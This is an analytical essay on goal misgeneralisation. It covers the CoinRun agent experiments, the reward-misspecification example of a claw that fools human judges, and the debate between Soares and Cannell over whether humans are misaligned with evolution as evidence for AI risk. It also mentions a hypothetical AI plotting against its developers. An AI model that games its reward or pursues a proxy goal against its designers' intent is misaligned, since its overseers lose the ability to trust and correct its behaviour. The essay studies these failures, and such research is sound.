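# Whether Claims of Goal Misgeneralisation Need Historical Evidence

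## What goal misgeneralisation is and what would count as historical evidence of it

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one that its training or selection rewarded. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system until the scores are high. If two goals would have earned the same scores in every training situation, the system may have learned either one, and nobody sees a difference until the two goals lead to different behaviour. The intended goal is the one that the training was meant to instil. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a proxy goal as one that encourages behaviour similar to the intended goal's during training, but not in the new environments where people later use the system.

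Such situations usually arise through a distribution shift, a change between the situations a system learned in and those it meets later. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines it more exactly as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. Some situations become more common, others rarer, and some may appear for the first time. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in training.

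The term "goal misgeneralisation" usually describes a failure that someone has observed. But people also apply it to systems that have not failed yet, arguing that the system already has the wrong goal and that this will become apparent when circumstances change. The best-known case is our own species. One side accepts only the observed record of reproductive success as evidence, while the other argues from present human motives and from environments that humans may face in the future. Such arguments need to be judged carefully because "it has the wrong goal" and "there is no historical evidence for that" can each mean several things.

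### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system (an "agent") takes actions and receives numerical rewards for them. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may stop doing anything useful, which is a failure of capability, or it may keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose training maximises a reward R, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably, but as though it were maximising some other reward R′.

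"As though" needs a test, and they supply one. Take the path τ that the agent follows through the environment and compare two explanations of it. On one, an agent is trying to maximise some reward function R. On the other, a mere "device" d is following a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate reward functions or all the candidate rules, with η as the weight that each candidate has beforehand:

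p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The agent has undergone goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths there. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths in a small grid. Some paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the test classed these as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. Other paths wandered at random until they struck a memorised route, and for these the probability was about 0.07. The method therefore separates a wrong goal from lost competence, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to define a sensible prior weighting of objectives. In practice, people mostly judge by watching how the agent behaves.

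*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well there. A system is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also uses a stronger notion, the internally represented goal. A system has such a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead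 to some favoured set of outcomes.

A system can also go wrong because the reward was wrong. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match what the designer prefers. In one example they give, people trained an agent to grasp a ball with a claw by judging its attempts. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the judges rewarded it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by how the system scores on its training reward while it misbehaves. The score is high if the system is exploiting a misspecified reward and low if it has misgeneralised. Some writers call any wrong goal "misspecified", which obscures the practical point that a better reward function would not have helped with misgeneralisation.

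### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not played before. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can have as many as they like.

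Langosco and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2021, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, and taking it earned 10 points and ended the episode. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the agents without further training. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Training runs with different random seeds produced the same behaviour.

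It is less clear than the usual retelling suggests how completely the agents ignored the coin, because an agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their company was promoting its own remedy, so they had a reason to want the standard agent to look bad, but a figure lower than 59% would have served that purpose better. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that seeing the coins had not helped it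 collect them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't detect it would, so the agent may have had a slight tendency to move towards the coin. All three groups agree that the agents mostly ignored it.

Small changes to the training levels also weakened the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over only the last fifth of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Both changes left the reward as it was but added distinguishing environments to training, which are levels where an agent heading for the coin would behave differently from one heading for the end.

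Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments, which include CoinRun, as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun shows that it can occur in a small network playing a simple game. Present general-purpose systems go through several stages of training on far more varied material, and the evidence for goal misgeneralisation in them is weaker than CoinRun's fame might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain the idea. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. They based the rating on a single study and were not sure that it had found a wrong goal, since the behaviour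 might have been random or inconsistent.

### Four claims that people run together

On the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, low reward in the new environment is part of what goal misgeneralisation is. Strictly, then, it has not happened until the system has failed. Someone who asserts it beforehand must mean something else, and there are at least four candidates:

- This system has a proxy goal. (The agent aims at the right-hand end of the level and not at the coin.)
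- This system would act on its proxy goal in environment E. (Put the coin in the middle and the agent will run past it.)
- Processes of this kind often produce proxy goals. (Agents that learn from levels with a fixed coin tend to learn the wrong thing.)
- The result would be a near-total failure. (The agent would collect almost no coins.)

An agent can have a proxy goal without showing it in a particular environment E. The proxy shows only if it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal in E and the agent's skills still work there. If the coin is at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that has learned to go right looks faultless. In a badly garbled level it might just get stuck, as another agent did when Shah and colleagues turned its view of its world upside down.

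Inferring a goal from behaviour is also unreliable, because behaviour in one environment usually fits several proxy goals. An agent that runs to the end of a level might have the goal of moving right or of reaching a wall. The evidence needed to show that a system has a proxy goal depends on which of the two notions of a goal is meant. If a goal is only a way of describing behaviour in a setting, the claim amounts to a set of predictions about what the system would do, and one defends it by defending those predictions. If a goal is something that the system represents and plans towards, there is also a fact about its internal workings to look for, and the system could have such a goal for years without misbehaving.

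The claim about processes concerns frequency, so a striking example does little to support it. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralisation needs: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. They think that almost every real task meets both. But they add that the conditions are not sufficient, since much depends on the learning method's inductive biases, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. "This kind" is also ambiguous. It could mean the same code with a new random seed, reinforcement learning in general, or any process that selects for success, including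 natural selection. The evidence for the narrowest reading is good, but it does not automatically support the widest.

CoinRun counts against making near-total failure part of what goal misgeneralisation means. The agent with the wrong goal still took the coin in more than half of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that pursued the coin after a human had picked out the right goal for it, and that agent succeeded in 71.70% of levels. On those numbers, the wrong goal lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and the difficulty of the levels accounted for the remaining failures. The exact figure deserves caution because it comes from one company's tests of its own product, but it shows that an agent can definitely have the wrong goal and still be far from total failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* draws a related distinction for advanced AI.

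That 2026 essay grants that goals will misgeneralise to some degree when systems enter new environments, but argues that such errors become less likely and narrower in range as systems become more capable and encounter more of the world. One can accept that some misgeneralisation will occur and still deny that it will lead to disaster.

CoinRun cannot show how much harm goal misgeneralisation could do, because the lowest possible score is zero. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal does no more harm in the game than one that falls into the first pit. Langosco and colleagues worry about settings without such a limit, where an agent could use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

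### What "historical evidence" can mean

The demand for historical evidence can also be read narrowly or broadly. In its narrowest sense, it is a demand for an observed failure of the system in question. The moved-coin trial is such evidence. It establishes how the agent acts in levels like those of the trial, and it is strong evidence that the agent has some proxy goal, but it does not show which one. By itself, it supports no conclusion about how often training goes wrong in this way, and it measures the damage only in the environments tested.

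History might instead mean the system's past behaviour, including its successes. The CoinRun agent had a long record of reaching the coin before anyone moved it, and that record is good evidence of skill. It is almost useless for deciding between the coin and the end of the level, since the two lay side by side. Taking the coin also ended the episode, so the record could not contain a single case of the agent running on past it. (Why a record of success can fit two goals equally well has a more formal explanation, which comes later.)

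A more varied record can provide better evidence if someone examines the right part of it. Suppose that 2% of the levels in a record have the coin in a random place. An agent that ignored the coin would lose at most two percentage points from its overall score, and less than one if it still picked up half of the displaced coins by accident. Its average would still look excellent, so someone would have to examine those levels separately, or watch what the agent did in them, to detect the wrong goal.

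Past observations of a system's motives or internal workings also count as historical evidence, even when they involve no failure. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An investigator could have found this without ever letting the agent play a level with a moved coin, and would then have had good reason to suspect a proxy goal.

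The critic's value estimates correctly showed that the coin did not matter, but they would have been a worse guide to what the agent would do. They were highest beside the end wall, which suggests an agent that seeks the wall and stays there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor was following "move right" while the critic valued "be at the wall", so these observations of the agent's internals had pointed to the wrong proxy.

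Finally, the record of other systems can be evidence. Several research teams have trained CoinRun agents on levels with the coin in a fixed place and seen them run past it when it was moved. Someone who trains another agent the same way has very good reason to expect the same behaviour before testing it. This kind of evidence most directly shows how often a training process produces proxy goals, and therefore how likely a new agent is to have one. It is weaker the less the new system resembles the old ones. Brown and Young (2026) have begun to make such inferences systematic in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes through more than 100 different training sequences, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and built a model that predicts an agent's preferences in those environments from its training alone.

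A claim of goal misgeneralisation does not always require an observed failure of the system itself. Nobody has seen the new CoinRun agent fail, and the prediction that it will run past the coin is still well supported. But that prediction relies on failures seen in similar agents, so a critic may fairly reply that it still depends on historical evidence. Ngo and colleagues urge researchers to reason about severe risks before anyone has clearly observed them, while granting that such reasoning calls for caution. Their argument gives a reason to want early warnings, but it does not show that any particular warning is justified.

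The question is whether historical evidence is necessary, and it has to be asked separately for each claim. These claims include that a system has a proxy goal, that it would act on that goal in a specified environment, that processes like the one that made it often produce such goals, and that the outcome would be a near-total failure. Each claim might require one or more of four kinds of evidence, or none: an observed failure of that system, a revealing pattern in its past behaviour, earlier observations of its motives or internals, and the record of other systems.

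## The argument that only observed history counts

The dispute over human evolution began as an argument about AI. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI system will eventually become competent far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and his central analogy for it is the history of our species.

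Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Natural selection favoured apes with high fitness, but the apes could not have aimed at fitness because they could not reason about it. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about fitness, but Soares points out that they did not start eating and having sex for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. If fitness is the intended goal, in the loose sense of what selection favoured, then hunger and lust are proxy goals that humans kept even after they could reason about fitness directly.

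Soares expects skills to carry over better than goals because systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. Capable systems therefore tend to reason in similar ways, but he sees nothing comparable that would lead them to any particular goal. He observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their ordinary desires with the pursuit of genetic fitness.

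Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, restated the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time with food as the main example. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that prehistoric humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but that selection gave them a liking for sugar and no desire for energy itself. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Soares told the *Clearer Thinking* podcast that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved.

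In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the obvious objection that most people do want children. They imagine a treatment that prevents illness and lengthens healthy life by replacing all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually welcome it for their children. If so, people care about children and families but hardly at all about DNA, and the long-run outlook for human genes is poor. The argument moves from what people want now to what they would do with a technology that nobody has built.

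### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell rejects that kind of argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. "Alignment" in this debate means that a system's goals, or the results it brings about, agree with those of whatever made it. Cannell thinks that Soares resembles an engineer who finds one component of a machine odd and fails to notice how well the whole machine works. His case has five premises:

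- The selecting process's own score is the only measure of alignment. It does not matter what individual humans think about when they eat or have sex.
- Humans score more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species, which is a factor of over 10,000.
- If intelligence often led species to stop serving their genes, there would be traces of intelligent species that died out.
- Nobody has found such traces.
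- Forecasts that humans will fail in future are not evidence, since the failure has not happened.

Cannell concludes that the evolution of human intelligence was a great success for alignment. He also thinks technology develops much as species do, so he expects AI to turn out comparably well.

He gives no source or calculation for the factor of 10,000, but it is about right for population. About eight billion people are alive, and no other great ape species has as many as 800,000 members. The ratio is slightly higher because humans have destroyed much of the other apes' habitat, but humans would far outnumber them anyway.

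The high score is harder to interpret. One commenter on Cannell's post preferred to measure success by a species' total body mass, and cattle score higher than humans on that measure. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, not because their brains are unusually well aligned. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence about an animal's goals.

### What natural selection rewards

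Cannell counts copies of human genes. A pseudonymous commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals in the same population, rather than genes with many copies as such. A gene can increase in number while becoming less common relative to its rivals.

TekhneMakre's example has two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Suppose that n organisms carry A, and ignore the fact that many organisms carry genes in pairs. Let w be the number of offspring that an organism would otherwise leave, s the advantage to carriers and c the harm that each copy does to everyone. Then the numbers of offspring are:

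carriers of A: w(1 + s)(1 − cn)

non-carriers: w(1 − cn)

The harm is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when comparing them. Carriers of gene A leave 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, and A spreads through the species even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. Gene B slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone, so its carriers leave only 1 − s times as many offspring as non-carriers. Natural selection therefore removes B, although each copy made the population larger and someone who counts copies would call B the better gene.

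Cannell replied that groups and whole species also replicate and compete. A gene like A may do badly in the long run if it destroys the organisms that carry it, and organisms have evolved defences against genetic material that spreads at its host's expense. In the same thread, someone pointed out that a gene could shrink a population from a million to ten and still reach a relative frequency of 100% if all ten survivors carried it. Natural selection does not have the purpose of avoiding extinction, and this outcome looks absurd only if one assumes that it does. TekhneMakre's side holds that nearly all the selection that shaped organisms took place within populations, without denying that species compete.

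TekhneMakre has the stronger argument, with one qualification that the example itself includes. When a species has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring the number of copies. Farming and technology have given humans a great deal of room over the last 10,000 years, so the number of copies may be a fairer measure for that period than for most of evolution, but the human brain mostly evolved before then.

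Humanity as a whole can neither succeed nor fail on relative frequency, because the shares of competing versions of a gene always add up to 100%, whether the population is ten or ten billion. Only particular genes and the individuals who carry them can succeed on this measure. Cannell is therefore wrong to say that humans succeed on every reasonable measure.

Cannell and TekhneMakre discussed this in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell considers individuals irrelevant, since in many species only a tiny fraction reproduce, and selection works because some fail. TekhneMakre answers that the reason for the failure matters. An animal's early death is no evidence about its goals, but many people could obviously have more offspring if they tried, and they don't try. Cannell replies that, in evolutionary terms, it makes no difference whether someone died early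 or chose to have no children. That is true if we only count offspring, but the dispute is about whether that count is enough to judge whether humans are misaligned with evolution.

Cannell also uses a looser standard of success when he considers the future. When commenters suggested that people might one day transfer their minds to computers, he replied that the information in DNA matters, not the molecule, so detailed simulations of ancestors would count. One commenter objected that this notion of DNA is so broad that almost any future could count as a success for evolution. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes made the related point that the history of evolution so far fits many different objectives equally well.

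Kaj Sotala denies that selection targets fitness. Someone who breeds moths for pale wings is selecting for paleness. One can calculate the fitness of the gene for pale wings afterwards, but this only measures how strongly the breeder favoured it. Natural selection also favours different traits at different times. Soot once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave pale moths the advantage again. On this view, selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including desires for sex and for children, and most people still have them.

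If Sotala is right that fitness was never a target, then Soares's claim that humans abandoned it and Cannell's claim that they hit it both fail. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had accepted part of this objection, agreeing that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, since evolution does not plan ahead and has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for X and produces a planner that pursues Y.

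X still has to be specified, because most people are selection-misaligned if X is leaving more copies of one's genes than one's rivals do, but not if X is caring for one's children. Soares's argument doesn't depend on this choice. It relies only on the factual claim that human desires led to reproduction in the conditions where they evolved and might not do so in very different ones.

### Zero or the maximum

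Cannell and his critics also mean different things by success. A commenter on his post described two possible worlds. In the first, human desires serve human genes only while conditions resemble those of the distant past and people do not become too powerful, so the future would contain a small fraction of the gene copies it could have contained. In the second, the desires serve the genes even without those conditions, and the fraction stays large. The commenter thought we probably live in the first world and took Cannell to think we live in the second.

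Cannell replies that even the first world would be a partial success. He counts any outcome better than extinction or near-extinction as a success, and a few million humans would be enough, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations. He compares evolution's score to wealth, where nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure even though the largest attainable fortune might be $100 trillion. He adds that he is answering warnings that AI will kill everyone, not that it will merely keep humanity below 1% of what it could have had.

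The argument that only observed history counts is a fair response to a claim of near-total failure, because human history so far contains no such failure. One commenter who disagreed with Cannell about much else said the same. But the argument does not refute the claim that humans have proxy goals, because a system can have a proxy goal without failing completely, as the CoinRun agent did.

In the dialogue Cannell tries to get from the high score to a limit on the misalignment itself. Let W[0] be the world about 10,000 years ago and W[T] the world today. B(W) measures how well a world suits human brains and E(W) how well it scores on evolutionary fitness. His argument is then:

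W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

People reshaped the world to suit B, and the result scores highly on E. Cannell infers that any difference between B and E had little effect, but this does not follow. Measuring that effect would require comparing today's score with the score of a world that people had reshaped to suit E, and he does not estimate the second score. His premises support the more modest conclusion that pursuing B has not been ruinous for E so far.

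TekhneMakre's explanation of the high score requires little agreement between B and E. People create technology for their own reasons. Technology gives them power, and a more powerful species will have more members for a time, whatever it wants the power for. If this is right, population growth is weak evidence about human goals, because people with many different goals would have produced it.

Cannell's threshold has another problem. At one point in the comments, he says that alignment has failed only if the species goes extinct. By that rule, no living species can be misaligned, so saying that humans have not failed means only that they still exist. Nor could anyone use the rule to detect misalignment in time to prevent a failure.

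Cannell does argue that the success will last. Human reproduction depends on many overlapping drives, and some people consciously want as many descendants as possible. If the other drives began to fail, those people's genes would spread. Several commenters agreed that groups with few children eventually give way to groups with many. Others replied that selection needs many generations to do this, while technology can transform human life within one or two. They may be wrong about the relative speeds, but Cannell cannot reject their reply for relying on circumstances that have not yet arisen, because his own argument does the same.

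### The missing ruins

Since one species is a small sample, Cannell looks for evidence from others. If intelligence commonly made species stop reproducing, he argues, we might have found signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He knows of no such evidence.

How much this shows depends on how many such species there were to find. Suppose that k other species on Earth reached human-like intelligence. Let q be the chance that such a species died out because of it, and d the chance that we would have found its remains by now. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding nothing is:

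(1 − qd)^k

If, for illustration, k = 10 and d = 0.5, the chance of finding nothing is about 0.25% when q is 0.9 and about 60% when q is 0.1. An empty record would then favour the lower value of q by more than 200 to 1. But if k is zero, the chance of finding nothing is 100% whatever q is, so an empty record is no evidence about q. It is also weak evidence if d is very small, as it may be for cities tens of millions of years old.

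There is good reason to think k is small. A commenter on Cannell's post suggested that intelligence may be rare, or that the first species to acquire it soon moves beyond biology, so the transition happens only once per planet. The absence of survivors also suggests a small k, because if ten species had become intelligent and few had failed, some of the others should still be here. A low failure rate would explain only the lack of ruins, while a low number of intelligent species would also explain the lack of survivors. An earlier success might have prevented humans from evolving. In that case, any earlier intelligent species must have failed, and the lack of ruins suggests there were none.

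Our own survival is weaker evidence than it looks because only those who exist can make observations, an effect called observer selection. If there were 1,000 planets, each with one intelligent species, and 990 of those species died out early, observers on the other ten planets would look back on an unbroken record of survival. They would see the same record if all 1,000 species had survived.

Cannell acknowledges that if failure were too common, we would not be here to discuss it. That is a good reason to look for ruins, since an earlier species could have died out without preventing humans from evolving.

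Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and some hold that one's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Cannell argues along these lines that successful civilisations would probably run many simulations of their own history and failed ones would run none, so a creature that finds itself living through history is more likely to be in a history that turns out well. But this argument relies on a guess about what future civilisations will do, so it is odd to use it to support a case that excludes forecasts.

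### Whether a forecast can be evidence

When a commenter predicted that humans would soon put an end to life based on DNA, Cannell replied that such predictions have no place in the argument. "For rational minds, evidence is strictly historical," he wrote, citing as his model Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then predicts the next observation by adding up the weights of the programs that lead to each possibility.

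Cannell is right that Solomonoff induction never treats its own predictions as new data. It rules out a program only when an actual observation contradicts that program. But those observations need not be scores. A survey of how many children people want is as much an observation as a census of how many they have. Two programs can also agree on everything up to today and then diverge, with one predicting continued growth and the other collapse. Solomonoff induction gives a probability to each, even though the collapse has not happened.

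Cannell also accuses his opponents of arguing in a circle. On his account, they argue that AI is going to destroy humanity, so human genes will disappear. Evolution therefore failed to align human minds, which shows that alignment is hard, and so AI is going to destroy humanity. Cannell is right to reject this argument, because it assumes its conclusion. In the dialogue, TekhneMakre wrote that technology "temporarily" produced more copies of human DNA, and Cannell likewise objected that the word already assumes that humanity is doomed.

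But people can predict the end of human DNA without assuming a disaster. Some of Cannell's critics expected it to happen in a future that goes well, in which people live as uploaded minds or in bodies without genes. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parents give up their children's DNA for the sake of the children's health, and the argument does not assume an AI catastrophe. One can doubt that parents would do this, but the reasoning is not circular.

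The sound part of Cannell's rule is a ban on counting the same evidence twice. Let O be everything that someone has observed, H the hypothesis that human goals will stop serving human genes, and F the fact that a person who reasons from O would forecast H. Then:

P(H | O, F) = P(H | O)

The forecast F follows from the observations O, so adding F to the evidence leaves the probability of the hypothesis H unchanged. A forecaster who becomes more confident in H because of F has made a mistake. But if O itself makes H more likely, that support is legitimate, even when H is about the future.

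TekhneMakre answers the demand for history by arguing that "our stated and felt intentions count as historical evidence about our intentions." Men rarely take much interest in donating sperm, and many couples who could raise children take care not to conceive. TekhneMakre also reports hoping for an end to the whole regime of multiplying DNA. These are all facts about people today, and they can be observed without waiting for an extinction. How far they reveal what people would do in new circumstances is a separate question.

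A commenter on Cannell's post imagined developers whose interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, showed that their system was plotting to kill them. The developers would have hard evidence of a problem while they were still alive. Cannell agreed that mental states observed inside an AI would be valid evidence, and he contrasted this with merely predicting that the AI will kill someone and then updating on the prediction. Since he accepts observed motives as evidence about AI, he needs some other reason to exclude them as evidence about humans.

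He argues that people's opinions are unreliable. He thinks today's opinions about the distant future are worth little, just as opinions from 1900 would have been little use for predicting 2023. That may well be true, and it would justify giving such statements little weight. But it is an objection to the strength of the evidence, and the rule that evidence must be historical does not support it.

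Cannell supplied a small piece of this evidence himself when he said that one would hope for some decoupling from reproductive fitness eventually, since the alternative was to be fruitful and multiply forever. Another participant replied that this hope was itself a case of misalignment with evolution. Cannell conceded that he was somewhat misaligned with the goal if one defined it narrowly as copying DNA molecules, but added that he was having children and was not a species. Although one man's hopes do not show where humanity is heading, they do show that someone can observe a motive that departs from a goal before it has harmed that goal.

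If present observations can support a prediction of failure, other observations must be able to count against it. Soares anticipates the complaint that his view is unfalsifiable. He thinks it matters little either way that language models answer moral questions well, and he admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AI systems that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, but he cannot specify the thresholds beforehand, which makes his prediction hard to test.

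Cannell also predicts an outcome that nobody has observed. He infers from the human record that AI will probably go well if technological development is similar enough to biological evolution. His opponents make the same kind of inference when they use the motives people have now to support a claim about the future.

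## What present motives show about goals that have not yet caused failure

A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and we know this from the structure of glass and from other glasses that have broken. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, which is a property of how a thing would behave in certain conditions. If goals are dispositions too, people could already have goals that would lead to failure in conditions they have never met.

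The comparison with glass supports the argument from motives less than it first seems to, because we judge glass to be fragile partly from a long record of it breaking. We have no such record of other versions of humanity acquiring advanced technology. The case that humans have a proxy goal therefore has to rely more on what people's motives are and how they work.

### Dispositions that do not show

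The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simple conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The analysis fits most glasses, which would break if struck, but philosophers have found cases that it doesn't fit well.

A disposition can appear or vanish just when something triggers it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct electricity if touched. A device that works in reverse makes a live wire go dead just before contact, so the wire doesn't conduct when touched. Philosophers call such devices finks.

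Other things, called masks, hide a disposition without removing it. A glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, though it is as fragile as ever. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill those who swallow it even if an antidote would save them. Mimickers produce the behaviour when the disposition is absent. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound of styrofoam and tore the dish apart on hearing it.

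In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis proposed a repair that deals with finks. In simplified form, an object is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. The live wire has free electrons, and it would conduct if it kept them. But the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break, so the repair does not obviously help with masks. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest instead that the object must do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. A fragile glass breaks in enough of them, even though it doesn't break when packed. But nobody has a good way to measure proportions of possible cases.

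All of these problems arise with human desires. Someone may sincerely intend to stay childless, then change their mind when a partner becomes pregnant. Another person may want three children but be unable to afford them, and a farmer may have ten because the farm needs labour. Counting the children that these last two people have would mislead us about what they want. If we relied on the first person's stated intention, we would wrongly predict that they will not have a child.

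Many philosophers think that desires are dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, and notes that even one opponent of the view calls a version of it the "standard theory" of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that judging an action to be good can also dispose a person to do it, so a disposition to act does not distinguish desires from such judgements. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues that people can want things that no action could bring about, and so can have desires they are not disposed to act on. Ashwell (2014) thinks that newer work on dispositions may undermine the assumptions behind objections to the dispositional view.

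These disagreements matter less here because the argument about fitness depends on whether the relevant desires affect what people would do, and desires about sex, money and children plainly do. It does not depend on desires being nothing more than dispositions.

A person can also have conflicting desires. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that someone who wants coffee for its taste but also wants to refrain in order to sleep has conflicting behavioural dispositions. Someone who wants both children and a career may have no children, one or five, depending on circumstances. Having no children is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't want them.

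### The argument from motives

The argument can be set out as follows:

- People have motives other than increasing their genetic fitness.
- Those motives would still guide them in some new conditions.
- In some of those conditions, the motives and fitness call for different actions.
- People are therefore already disposed to depart from fitness in those conditions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is conditional. It leaves open whether the conditions will arrive and how much fitness would suffer if they did. A glass kept in a cupboard can be fragile for a hundred years without breaking. Predicting that human genes will disappear requires two further premises, that such conditions are coming and that nothing will offset the damage.

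TekhneMakre makes this stronger prediction in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. He or she argues that humans already visibly pursue things other than fitness, and will therefore score very low on it when they have the power to get what they want. TekhneMakre admits that the present case is fuzzier, because it requires comparing people with what they could have achieved by trying to maximise fitness. That comparison is possible now, without relying on the prediction.

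The premise about new conditions is the most open to doubt, since a new environment might change people's motives, as a fink changes whether a wire is live. But some history supports it. Fear of disease once led people to pray and later to develop vaccines. Their behaviour changed because their knowledge had changed, while the fear remained much the same. In such cases, motives predict behaviour in new conditions better than past behaviour does.

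### What people say they want

TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre. Someone who cared only about their own genes would presumably be delighted. The reaction is evidence of a present motive, whatever happens later, though it comes from one person considering a scenario most people have never considered.

The United Nations Population Fund asked people in several countries how many children they would ideally have. According to Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?*, the most common answer in every country was two, which 38% of women and 35% of men gave. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would rarely stop at two if they could support more. But some respondents may have allowed for the cost of children when they named their ideal, in which case their answers reflect their circumstances as well as their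 wishes.

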